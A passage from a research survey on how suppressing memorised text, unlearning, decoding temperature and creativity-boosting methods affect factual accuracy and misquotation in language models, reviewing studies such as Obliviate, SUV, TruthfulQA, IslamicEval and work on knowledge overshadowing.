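On short answers, rewriting preserved almost everything, while MemFree did not. But this is a weak test of rewriting, because the correct answers to the *New York Times* questions are at most three words long. A reply that short can't contain a quotation long enough to trigger a rewrite, so BloomScrub probably left most replies unchanged.

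In prose, BloomScrub did slightly worse than MemFree. One reason may be that MemFree often makes only trivial changes, which spoil the prose but leave the facts intact. Both Wei and colleagues and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that its output got past the filter with misspellings or extra spaces, as in "Bill is forecast to approach Bermuda", where the model had dropped the "ed" from "forecasted".

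MemFree can still produce factual errors. In one example, its continuation of an article about the HPV vaccine Gardasil gave the schedule as three doses over six weeks. The version written under the system prompt correctly gave six months. Blocking the word "months" would explain the mistake, but the example doesn't show which words the filter blocked.

One example from BloomScrub shows how rewriting can introduce errors. The model's draft was about Ali Hassan al-Majid, the Iraqi official known as "Chemical Ali", but it began mid-sentence with the words "chemical nickname". The first rewrite called him "the notorious chemical nickname", and the second called him a "chemical engineer", which he was not. The final version also changed the reason for the delay in his execution from politics to the complexity of the trials. The system had marked a phrase about a poison gas attack for rewording,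 but the rewriter left the attack out. Both rewrites kept the draft's false claim that al-Majid was sentenced to death in 1988, when he was in fact leading the campaign against the Kurds.

Overall, the prose scores suggest slightly more fabrication after suppression, but the comparison favours copying. A recited continuation matches the real article by definition, whereas a true detail from elsewhere can count as fabricated. The scores also come from a single judge model. Still, rewriting that preserves every detail shouldn't lower the scores much, so the al-Majid errors suggest that at least part of the drop reflects more fabrication.

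Allowing BloomScrub to refuse raised its scores from 2.1 to 2.4 on the *New York Times* articles and from 2.5 to 2.6 on the CNN articles. It then scored higher than the unprotected model on the *New York Times* articles, because a refusal contains no fabricated claims. Allowing refusals also made its output less relevant.

### Removing selected passages from the weights

Filters have to run every time a model writes. Two other methods change the weights instead, and both report very little loss of ability.

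Obliviate adapts the Goldfish loss to a finished model. Russinovich and Salem marked a token at regular intervals in each memorised passage, usually after every five tokens. At each marked position, they removed the original token from the model's ten most probable choices and trained the model to match the probabilities that remained:

$$q(w)=\frac{p(w)}{\sum_{v\neq\text{original}}p(v)}$$

For example, if the original word has a probability of 80% and two alternatives have 12% and 8%, the alternatives rise to 60% and 40%. A second part of the training keeps the predictions for unmarked tokens close to what they were.

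The researchers tested four models with between six and eight billion parameters, using ten newly written articles and excerpts from ten well-known books. For the articles, which they had first trained the models to recite, the longest match fell from hundreds of words to fewer than 12. TruthfulQA scores changed by between −0.2 and +1.2 percentage points. They report that no benchmark fell by more than 1%, but their results include drops of about two points for Qwen on Winogrande, a test of common sense.

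The TruthfulQA result shows that Obliviate did not make the models generally more likely to repeat popular myths. It doesn't show whether they still knew the facts in the ten articles, which would have been more relevant to test. If a marked token is a date, the training teaches the model to write a different date in that sentence. This could create a factual error in a news report, though it hardly matters in an excerpt from *Moby Dick*.

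Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SUV*, worked on a much larger scale, with 500 famous books. They searched the books for passages that Llama 3.1 8B could recite and had the model write a different continuation for each, in another genre. They then used preference tuning to favour the new continuation. They limited the damage to other abilities by removing the part of each training step that would have made ordinary text harder to predict, and by discouraging changes to weights that matter for such text.

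The number of book segments that the model substantially reproduced fell from 1,264 to 23. Its MMLU score fell from 65.4% to 64.6% with both safeguards and to 54.9% without them. A sharp drop in knowledge after suppression can therefore come from careless training rather than from the model's dependence on the memorised text.

ParaPO trains a model to prefer text with the same meaning as the original, while SUV trains it to prefer text with different content. Given the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the SUV model wrote that the Dursleys were "boring people" who had made money from the wizarding world. In the book, they want nothing to do with magic. The change is harmless in a new story, but it would be a hallucination if the user had asked what the book says. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested only general knowledge and common sense, not knowledge of the books.

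### Why an unlearned model can be fluent and wrong

Fabrication is easier to see when the aim is to remove a fact and not just its wording. In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) took a version of Llama 2 7B that had learned the answers to TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, and made it unlearn some of them. When asked for the birthplace of an author called Evelyn Desmet, the original model correctly answered Brussels. After one kind of unlearning, it produced rambling text about a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth, and after another, called ULD, it gave the wrong answer "London, England".

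The London answer follows from the same arithmetic as Obliviate's. Suppose the model gives Brussels a probability of 90%, London 5%, Paris 3% and Ghent 2%. Removing Brussels raises London to 50%. The model has lost the fact but still has everything else it needs to write the sentence. It still predicts that a city comes next, and nothing in the change raises the probability of "I don't know".

*LLM Ghostbusters* (Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem with methods that only partly remove information. The model stops reciting the text but keeps some of the information, and its paraphrases can contain new errors.

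Even perfect unlearning would not prevent this, because a model that has never read about Evelyn Desmet may also guess a city. Tan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. ULD, the method that answered London, came closest of those they compared to a model retrained without the data, with a similarity score of 0.89.

Their own method, attention shifting, scored only 0.17 on that measure but was better at avoiding false answers. Attention weights determine how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction. The method first identifies the tokens that matter most for a fact by hiding each one and measuring how the model's uncertainty changes. It then trains the model to give those tokens less weight:

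$$\hat a_j=\frac{a_j(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_k a_k(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

Here *a*ⱼ is the original weight of token *j*, *m*ⱼ is 1 for an important token and 0 for any other, and λ sets the strength. Suppose "father" has a weight of 0.5, "hairdresser" 0.3 and all other words together 0.2. With λ at 0.9, these become about 0.18, 0.11 and 0.71. The model can no longer rely on the words that led it to the answer. A second part of the training strengthens attention to important words in text that the model should remember.

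GPT-4 judged the answers and found no false answers or leaked facts on the original questions. When the researchers reworded or scrambled the questions, the model hallucinated in 5% to 7% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 76% on questions about other invented authors and fell from 83% to 80% on general knowledge.

Tan and colleagues did not train the model on examples of refusals, but it began to refuse or give very short answers once it had less access to the facts. Its answer about Evelyn Desmet, "Nobody knows", was false because her birthplace is in the data, whereas "I don't know" would have been true. Tan and colleagues warn that the method may be poorly suited to creative writing because it encourages refusals and minimal answers.

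Developers can also train a model directly to say "I don't know" about chosen subjects. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, class this as a change in behaviour rather than unlearning, because the information may still be in the weights. But behaviour is what matters for preventing false answers, since a model that declines to answer does not replace Brussels with London.

Supplying a correct alternative also works. Spracklen and colleagues used unlearning to reduce a programming hallucination in which a model recommends software packages that don't exist. Their training suppressed the invented names and reinforced real ones, and the rate of invented packages fell by 88%. ParaPO's paraphrases also give the model an accurate alternative, while SUV's new storylines do not.

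### Counting false claims in prose

Most of these studies measure knowledge with multiple-choice or short-answer questions. These can show whether a model has lost facts, but a speech or an essay gives it many more chances to add false claims.

FActScore is an established measure of factual accuracy in longer text. A program splits the text into single claims and checks each one against a trusted source. The score is the share of claims the source supports. *Anchored Decoding* (2026), which presents a method for reducing copyright risk, uses it on biographies of 183 historical figures, some much better known than others. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) also uses it, for models whose training limits how much they can learn from any single document.

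The score needs to be read alongside the number of claims. Suppose a model writes a biography with 40 claims, 30 of them correct, for a score of 75%. After developers suppress copying, it writes a vaguer one with 20 claims, 16 of them correct. The score rises to 80% and false claims fall from 10 to 4, but the reader gets 14 fewer true facts.

Chen and colleagues' switchable version of Tulu would suit this test well. It could write biographies of the same people with copying allowed and with copying forbidden, using the same weights each time. Any increase in false claims would come from the switch, not from a difference in what the model had learned.

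## When does relying on memory produce errors and invented quotations?

A model that relies on memory can repeat a popular myth word for word, or begin a genuine quotation and make up the rest.

### Falsehoods that many people repeat

GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, gave the product of 1,241 and 123 as 14,812 instead of 152,643. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contrasts this kind of mistake with an *imitative falsehood*, a false answer that a model finds probable because people often write it. Better training should reduce multiplication mistakes but make imitative falsehoods more common, because a model that predicts human writing better also predicts the errors in it better.

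Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, for example, GPT-3 wrongly answered that you may develop arthritis. The best model they tested answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. GPT-3's scores were low partly because the researchers had tested many of the questions on it and dropped those it reliably got right.

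Larger models generally did worse on questions that involved a misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that mirrors reflect light, while the largest answered that you would have seven years of bad luck. Larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception, so the phrasing alone does not explain the errors.

A misattributed quotation can arise in the same way. Many people credit "Let them eat cake" to Marie Antoinette, although there is no good evidence that she said it. If 80% of the texts that name a speaker name her, hers is the most probable name, so a model using greedy decoding will get the wording right but misattribute the line to her every time.

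Recent models score much higher on TruthfulQA, but it is hard to know how much of the improvement is real. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Quote-Tuning's small multiple-choice gain was measured on that same version, so it is weak evidence of greater truthfulness.

TruthfulQA's creators responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer to each question, similar in length and format where possible. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* (2025) describes Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, as probably close to human performance.

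The new version has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses only six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negative words. It identified true answers with 68.9% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Negative words helped most, because the true answer to a question about a myth is often a denial. A model could therefore score well by favouring denials without identifying which claims are false. They removed the pairs in which these features most clearly revealed the true answer. On the remaining 476 of the 790 pairs, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2%.

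### Quotations that begin correctly and then drift

Suppose a user asks for the end of the Gettysburg Address, and a model writes that the living should be "dedicated here to the unfinished work we are in, to bind up the nation's wounds". This matches Lincoln's speech up to "work", but he continued "which they who fought here have thus far so nobly advanced". The rest of the model's version comes from his second inaugural address, which contains the words "finish the work we are in, to bind up the nation's wounds".

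This example is invented, but it shows how two memorised passages can join at a word they share. Lincoln never said the quoted sentence, yet eight of its 11 five-word runs (73%) occur in one or the other of his two speeches.

Even when a model recalls the right passage, its most likely wording may not be exact. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, gave an early Llama model the beginning of a passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The exact continuation had a probability of 14.3%, while two slightly altered versions had probabilities of 14.8% and 6.7%. Greedy decoding produced an altered version and would do so every time, so getting the same answer twice does not show that a quotation is correct.

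In some other cases, the exact text had no chance of appearing, while near copies had a combined probability of more than 85%. Cooper and colleagues were studying copyright and privacy, where a near copy can matter as much as an exact one, but in a quotation a single missing "not" can reverse the meaning.

The best figures on how often models misquote are for religious texts. In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) asked six models 251 questions in Arabic and told them to support their answers with quotations from the Qur'an and Hadiths (reports of what Muhammad said and did). Experts in Islamic studies then checked every quotation.

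| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadiths quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, further trained | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| The same Gemma model with retrieved texts | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
| Jais 13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

Llama produced more than 1,300 quotations, but only 38 verses and three Hadiths were correct. The instruction to quote partly explains the high number of quotations, but Qwen received the same instruction and quoted far fewer Hadiths. How often a model quotes is therefore a poor guide to how much text it has memorised. ALLaM, an Arabic-focused model, did best on verses but still misquoted 176 of them, along with 266 Hadiths.

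Some of these errors were small, since the rules counted even a wrong vowel mark as a mistake. But for about two-thirds of the incorrect quotations in the test set, the experts had no genuine text to offer as a correction. In those cases, the models seem to have written new text in the style of scripture rather than misquoted a real passage.

Every model tested quoted the Qur'an more accurately than the Hadiths. Mubarak and colleagues say this is because the Qur'an is fairly short and standardised, while the Hadith collections are much larger and more varied. A model's training data is therefore likely to repeat a verse in the same words more often than a Hadith.

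### Common facts that displace rarer ones

When asked to name a famous singer in North Korea, a model answered "Kim Jong Un". It associated the country so strongly with its leader that the word "singer" had too little influence on the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this *knowledge overshadowing* in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*. It can happen even when every statement in the training data is true, because the model combines part of one fact with part of another.

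The same group measured the effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). They trained models from scratch on artificial statements that came in two kinds, one common and one rare. The two kinds shared most of their words, but each had its own distinguishing words and its own correct ending. The researchers then counted how often a model gave the common ending to a rare statement. They divided this by how often it completed the common statements correctly, to get a relative hallucination rate *R*. As the common kind became more frequent, the rate followed

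$$R=\alpha\log\left(\frac{P}{P_c}\right)$$

where *P* is the number of common statements for each rare one, and α and *P*c are constants fitted to the results. Raising *P* from 2 to 10 therefore adds as much to the hallucination rate as raising it from 10 to 50.

The error rate also rose when the distinguishing words made up less of the prompt. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only one of seven tokens distinguishes the question from others about the country. Larger models also made more of these errors, but the largest had only 13 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for today's much larger models.

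Overshadowing happens when someone asks about a rare fact that resembles a common one, whereas Miao and Kearns found that repeating some true facts reduces hallucination in free writing. Both findings can be true, because more repetition can make a model more reliable on the common fact and less reliable on the rare one.

Memorised phrases can override instructions in the same way. In one of the training tasks, the model had to complete a proverb beginning "Action speaks louder than" so that it ended in "thoughts". The proverb normally ends in "words", so quoting it correctly would fail the task.

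To counter overshadowing, Zhang, Li and colleagues developed a method called CoDA. It hides parts of the prompt to find words that have too little influence on the answer, then strengthens that influence. If hiding "singer" raises the probability of "Kim Jong Un" from 40% to 50% but lowers that of a real singer from 20% to 4%, CoDA would favour the singer, whose name depends much more on the hidden word. This works only if the model has already learned a singer's name. Without further training, CoDA improved results by 13.1% on MemoTrap, a test in which familiar phrases cause models to make errors.

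### Errors that a model learns from its own reasoning

In the cases so far, the model learned from text that people wrote or researchers constructed. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) found that models can also learn false statements they made up themselves.

This happens during reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. The model tries a question several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt includes written reasoning, but the reward usually depends only on the final answer. In the researchers' example, a model writes in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona, then retracts this and gives the correct answer, "Mount Everest". The reward reinforces the whole attempt, including the sentence about Arizona.

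Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on QuALITY, a set of questions about articles and stories. They collected false statements from the reasoning in successful attempts and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false statement as one of four options. They then tested the models at intervals during training and gave each false statement *h* a memorisation score:

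$$m(h)=\text{average recall of } h \text{ afterwards}-\text{recall of } h \text{ just before}$$

Recall is 1 if the model chooses the false statement and 0 if it doesn't. If a model avoided a statement before training on it and chose it in three of six later tests, the score would be 0.5. For comparison, the researchers also tested false statements that the models had produced in answer to questions outside the training set.

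Recall rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points for false statements that training had reinforced, and by 0.17 points for the others. The models memorised their retracted statements almost as strongly as their uncorrected ones. The increase persisted through a second round of training. A standard penalty for moving too far from the original model reduced the score by only 0.52 points.

The effect was strongest on hard questions. A likely reason is that this kind of training compares each attempt with the others on the same question. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, earning 1 point for each correct one and 0 for each wrong one. The training signal for a correct attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. This is about 2.6 if only one attempt succeeds, but about 0.6 for each correct attempt if six succeed. Training therefore reinforces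 a single success on a hard question much more strongly, including any false statements in it.

Training also made the models less likely to reject these false statements. When "None of the above" was the correct option, they chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after the false statement had been reinforced. Their accuracy on new questions still improved, by an average of 3.2% on TriviaQA and 8.9% on QuALITY over two rounds of training, so a model can be learning falsehoods even while its accuracy score rises.

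A model that chooses a false option in a test may not include it in an essay. Atmakuru and Goyal found that the models also gave the false statements themselves a higher probability after training. But they did not measure how often the statements appeared in ordinary answers, and they relied on another model, GPT-4.1-mini, to determine which statements were false.

If false statements leave traces in a network, developers might use those traces to find what needs fixing. In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) look for words in a model's answers that trusted sources do not support and that the model predicts inconsistently. They identify the neurons (small computing units in the network) that contributed most to these words, then turn those neurons down while keeping the model's other predictions nearly unchanged.

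On one version of TOFU, the test with invented authors, the method scored 0.72 for forgetting selected information while keeping the rest, compared with 0.64 for the next best method. This result does not show that the model makes fewer false claims, because TOFU tests whether a model forgets answers that are correct within the test's invented world. The method also gives less weight to errors the model makes consistently, which may include popular myths. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues note that missing knowledge may call for correction rather than forgetting.

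### When is recalled wording trustworthy?

A recalled quotation is most likely to be right if the model has seen the same wording many times. Cooper and colleagues found that several models had strongly memorised exact quotations from a Malcolm X speech, the King James Bible and Barack Obama's 2004 convention speech. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, found that larger models were better at predicting the next word of famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. The pattern was regular enough to estimate the sizes of 19 open models closely (*R*² = 0.95). A text's fame therefore improves recall less when the model is small.

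The source also has to be reliable. An accurate copy from a website that misquotes Lincoln is still a misquotation.

The match must also be complete and include the attribution. *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition on detecting hallucinations in Arabic, notes that an answer can be mostly right but give the wrong verse number or name the wrong source. The organisers of the second IslamicEval competition, described in *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* (2026), therefore treat a verse, the text of a Hadith, its chain of narrators and its claimed source as separate items.

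Asking several models is a weaker check than it seems, because their agreement can be misleading. Disagreement is still a useful warning. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin use seven sets of model judgements to assess each religious quotation, and give no verdict when the judgements disagree too much. But in *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and answer one another's. The models picked the question writer's answer 54% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Similar training may lead models to invent similar things.

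Checking quotations against the original is more reliable than relying on memory. Alghifari, Kartiwi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM hallucinations in Quranic content*, found that most small open models reproduced fewer than 1% of Qur'anic verses exactly, and the best commercial model reproduced 69%. When smaller models could look verses up in a database, their accuracy rose above 95%.

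## Does making a model more creative make it less accurate?

When a model avoids familiar wording, what it writes instead may be a fresh image or a wrong date. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) claim in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that whatever lets a model write creatively necessarily makes it more likely to hallucinate. If they are right, discouraging a model from copying might cause errors just by making its writing more creative.

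Researchers have tested the link between creativity and accuracy by changing how randomly a model picks its words, what its prompt asks for and how its internal parts behave. They also measure creativity in different ways, such as how much a model's answers differ from one another or how unexpectedly a story develops, so their results don't all concern the same thing.

### How temperature affects a phrase and a date

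Suppose a model writing about the Moon has two gaps to fill. One needs an image ("the Moon hung over the harbour like a ..."), and the other needs the year astronauts first drove a car on the Moon, which was 1971. Each gap has three candidates, with the same probabilities at a temperature of 1.

| Image | Year | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 1971 (correct) | 91% | 70% | 52% |
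| coin | 1972 | 7% | 20% | 28% |
| thumbprint | 1969 | 2% | 10% | 20% |

Raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 makes "thumbprint" about ten times as likely, but it also raises the chance of a wrong year from 9% to 48%. The calculation uses only the probabilities, so a temperature that makes unusual images more likely also makes unlikely dates more likely.

Raising the temperature reduces accuracy less when the model is more certain of a fact. If it gives the right year a probability of 99% and one wrong year 1%, a temperature of 2 raises the error rate only to 9%. But a biography with ten such facts would be entirely correct about 38% of the time, compared with 90% at a temperature of 1.

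Randomness can even improve accuracy when the most probable answer is a popular mistake. If a model assigns a probability of 80% to a myth and 20% to the truth, greedy decoding never produces the truth, while sampling at a temperature of 2 produces it a third of the time. Higher temperatures reduce accuracy only to the extent that a model's most probable answers are its most accurate ones.

### Limiting randomness where the facts are

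A temperature setting affects every word in a text, although only some words state facts. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* introduced nucleus sampling, which instead removes the least likely words. It selects tokens from the most probable down until their combined probability reaches a set level *p*, and draws only from those. With *p* at 0.9, the model in the example could no longer write "thumbprint" or "1969", but it would still write "1972" about 22% of the time.

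Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured how much this randomness reduces accuracy. They gave base models 16,000 prompts, some true and some false, and compared the continuations with Wikipedia. Their main measure of error was the share of names (of people, places and so on) in the output that did not appear in the relevant article.

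They also proposed a method called factual-nucleus sampling, which reduces the randomness as each sentence goes on. The level for the *t*-th token of a sentence is

$$p_t=\max\{\omega,\ p\,\lambda^{\,t-1}\}$$

where λ sets how fast the level falls and ω is its floor. With *p* and λ at 0.9 and ω at 0.3, the level is 0.9 for the first token and 0.81 for the second, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth. It returns to 0.9 when the next sentence begins. The reasoning is that "Samuel Witwer's father is" cannot be false yet, while the words that complete it can be. This is a crude rule, since a sentence can also open with a date and end with a metaphor.

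The table shows results for true prompts. Variety is the share of four-word runs that were distinct across ten continuations of the same prompt.

| Model and method | Names not in the article | Variety | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, greedy decoding | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
| 1.3B, nucleus sampling | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |
| 1.3B, factual-nucleus sampling | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| 1.3B with extra training, nucleus sampling | 31.6% | 0.81 | 1.4% |
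| 530B, greedy decoding | 20.9% | 0.08 | 15.9% |
| 530B, nucleus sampling | 33.3% | 0.90 | 0.1% |

Some of greedy decoding's accuracy probably comes from repetition, because a text that repeats one claim has few places for new mistakes. When the largest model continued a sentence about lung cancer, for example, it wrote the same American Cancer Society estimate over and over.

Lee and colleagues found that, for a given model, more varied writing came with more errors, and they conclude that variety and accuracy trade off. But a larger model can improve on both. The 530B model with nucleus sampling made fewer errors than the 1.3B model with greedy decoding, and its writing was far more varied.

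A modified form of extra training on Wikipedia had a similar effect, cutting the smaller model's error rate from 52.4% to 31.6% with little loss of variety. The researchers put the article's title before each sentence, so that the model could tell who "he" or "she" was, and trained it to predict only the second half of the sentence. Ordinary training on Wikipedia left the error rate at 52.5%, so more reliable text did not help by itself.

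### Asking for several answers at once

Modern chatbots often give nearly the same story every time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this to the people whose ratings guide post-training. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings, the raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. Suppose a rating equals an answer's real merit *r* plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model. Training on such ratings then produces a model with

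$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

where β sets how closely training holds the model to its original probabilities. Among answers of equal merit, this acts like a low temperature. If α equals β, γ is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5 and would raise "lantern" from 70% to 91% in the example. The same sharpening could raise the correct year to 91%, so it may make stories more alike and factual answers more accurate at the same time.

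Verbalized Sampling tries to recover the lost variety with a prompt that asks the model for several responses, for example five, with a probability for each. The prompt can also request unlikely responses. When the researchers asked directly for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", three samples all continued "Elara vanished". With the new prompt, one story was about an email from a friend, another was about the death of the last star, and a third was about a disc jockey's collapse.

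The method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, measured by how much the responses differed in meaning. For stories by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the diversity score rose from 23.4% to 34.6%, and an AI judge's quality rating stayed at about 66. But GPT-4.1's rating fell from 59.7 to 54.5.

Zhang and colleagues report that the method does not reduce factual accuracy. In one test, they collected 100 answers to each of 40 questions with many valid answers, such as "Name a US state".

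| Request | Share of valid answers found | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 10% | 100% |
| A plain list | 64% | 96% |
| A list with probabilities | 67% | 96% |

Errors rose from almost none to about 4%. This is a small increase, and the comparison favours the direct request because a model that keeps answering "California" never has to recall anything harder.

The plain list did nearly as well as the one with probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no clear advantage for Verbalized Sampling either. On simple questions, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possible answers within 100 attempts when the prompt just asked for all of them, compared with 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Asking for several answers at once may matter more than asking for their probabilities.

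Variety of this kind is different from originality. A model could tell five different jokes and have copied every one of them.

### Human stories are less predictable

Another approach is to compare models with professional writers. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, gave 28 models the beginnings of published *New Yorker* stories and of stories from writing workshops. Each model wrote the next sentence. The same model then scored its own sentence and the author's for surprise:

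$$\text{surprise}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(t_i\mid \text{everything before } t_i)$$

where *t*₁ to *t*ₙ are the sentence's tokens. The author's sentence was typically two to four times as surprising. If a model gives its own tokens a typical probability of 50%, a ratio of 2 means about 25% for the author's tokens, and a ratio of 4 about 6%.

Some of this gap would exist even if models were as inventive as people. A model generates a sentence from its own probabilities, so it usually assigns that sentence a higher probability than one written by a person. Sui therefore also measured how strongly the preceding text predicted each sentence. The models were still more predictable than the human writers by this measure, and the gap was about a quarter larger for creative writing than for essays or news.

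Instruction tuning usually widened the gap in surprise, but not always. The ratio for *New Yorker* stories rose from 2.2 to 3.9 for Gemma 3 4B, but fell very slightly for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B. So instruction tuning does not necessarily make a model's stories more predictable.

More surprising sentences also scored slightly higher with an automatic judge of writing quality. The abstract of the conference version calls this correlation strong, but the average correlations are between 0.07 and 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in quality scores.

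Sui argues that training for accuracy removes the uncertainty that literature needs. The experiment supports only part of this argument, because it did not measure accuracy. A model that wrote less predictable stories might answer factual questions just as well, since writing an unexpected plot does not require getting facts wrong.

### Do methods that reduce hallucination make models less creative?

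If creativity and hallucination come from the same process, methods designed to reduce hallucination should also make a model less creative. In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested three such methods on models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

In Chain of Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions that would test it, answers them and then revises the draft. If a draft said that Michael Collins walked on the Moon, a question about who stayed in orbit could lead the model to correct the mistake.

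DoLa compares predictions from different stages of the computation. A model processes text in a series of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction from an early one. Among words that the last layer finds plausible, DoLa favours those that have gained probability along the way:

$$\text{score}(w)=\log q_{\text{last}}(w)-\log q_{\text{early}}(w)$$

Suppose a model is naming the capital of Australia. The early layer gives "Sydney" a probability of 50% and "Canberra" 10%, and the last layer gives them 45% and 40%. Sydney is still ahead, but its probability has fallen slightly while Canberra's has quadrupled. If these are the only two candidates, DoLa gives Canberra about 82%.

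The third method, retrieval, looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt.

Banerjee and colleagues measured *divergent* creativity, the ability to come up with different ideas. They scored a model's programming solution by the share of its techniques that no human solution in the test had used, and stories by how little the wording repeated. The table shows the approximate range of changes across models and levels of difficulty.

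| Method | Programming | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3% | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

Chain of Verification usually raised creativity, DoLa usually lowered it, and retrieval had no consistent effect. The retrieval result is weak evidence because the retrieved documents were mostly coding tutorials that did not fit the problems well.

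Banerjee and colleagues measured each method's effect on creativity but not how much it reduced hallucination in the same models, so their figures don't show how much accuracy improves for a given loss of creativity. A program can also score well on the programming measure for using an unusual technique even if it fails. Still, the gains in creativity from Chain of Verification suggest that checking facts doesn't have to make a model less inventive. A model that checks its draft may detect dull ideas as well as false ones, although the researchers did not test why the method helped.

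The researchers also looked into DoLa, which subtracts an early layer's prediction. They found that early layers best predicted whether a model was about to produce an unusual solution. They then tried the reverse of DoLa, strengthening the five layers most closely linked to creativity and weakening the five least linked. This raised divergent creativity in Llama and Qwen models without reducing the share of programs that worked and met all the constraints. Writing a correct program is different from recalling a fact, but in this case more unusual solutions did not mean more mistakes.

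### Switching off components linked to creativity

In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) asked whether the same parts of a model contribute to both creativity and hallucination. They used two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

Each layer of these models contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a larger block that processes each token separately. Both add numbers to a running representation of the text. The researchers treated every attention head, and every quarter of a block, as one component. Their experiment had five steps:

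1. Replace a component's output with its average over a reference set of texts. The component still makes its usual contribution, but no longer responds to the text in front of it.
2. Have the model write stories, and measure how far creativity falls on two tests. One measures how much the meaning shifts from sentence to sentence, and GPT-4 judges the other.
3. Repeat this for every component, combine the rankings from the two tests and select the ten components that matter most.
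4. Replace each of the ten in turn while the model gives short answers to questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, always choosing the most probable token.
5. Do the same with 200 components chosen at random.

In symbols, the replacement for component *c* is

$$a_c(x)\ \leftarrow\ \bar a_c=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[a_c(x')\right]$$

where *x* is the current text and *x*′ ranges over the reference texts.

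Several of the ten replacements raised accuracy much more than the random ones did. For example, when asked for the slug-like gangster in *Star Wars*, the unmodified Llama answered "Greedo", but with one attention head replaced it correctly answered "Jabba the Hutt". The average length of answers and the models' ability to predict ordinary text hardly changed, so a general change in style is unlikely to explain the gains.

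This is striking because damaging part of a network normally makes it worse at answering questions. But Glazer and colleagues report results only for those of the ten that beat the random controls. If the others left accuracy unchanged or lowered it, creative writing would depend on some components that interfere with factual recall and some that don't.

Selection alone probably doesn't explain all the gains. With ten candidates, there is about a 40% chance that at least one lands in the top 5% by luck, but several large gains on two sets of questions are harder to explain by luck.

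The random controls are also a weak comparison. Most components probably have little effect on anything, whereas the researchers chose the ten because they had a large effect on stories. A stricter comparison would use components that matter just as much for another task, such as translation.

### Steering a model towards creativity

Glazer and colleagues also used *steering*, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction as it writes. To find the direction, they gave each model 50 sets of three words, such as "petrol, diesel, pump", with two different prompts. One asked for a creative story and ruled out the obvious plot, which here was filling up at a petrol station. The other asked for a straightforward story. Subtracting the average activity for the plain stories from the average for the creative ones gives a vector *v*, which the researchers added to the activity *h*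 at every token:

$$\tilde h=h+\alpha v$$

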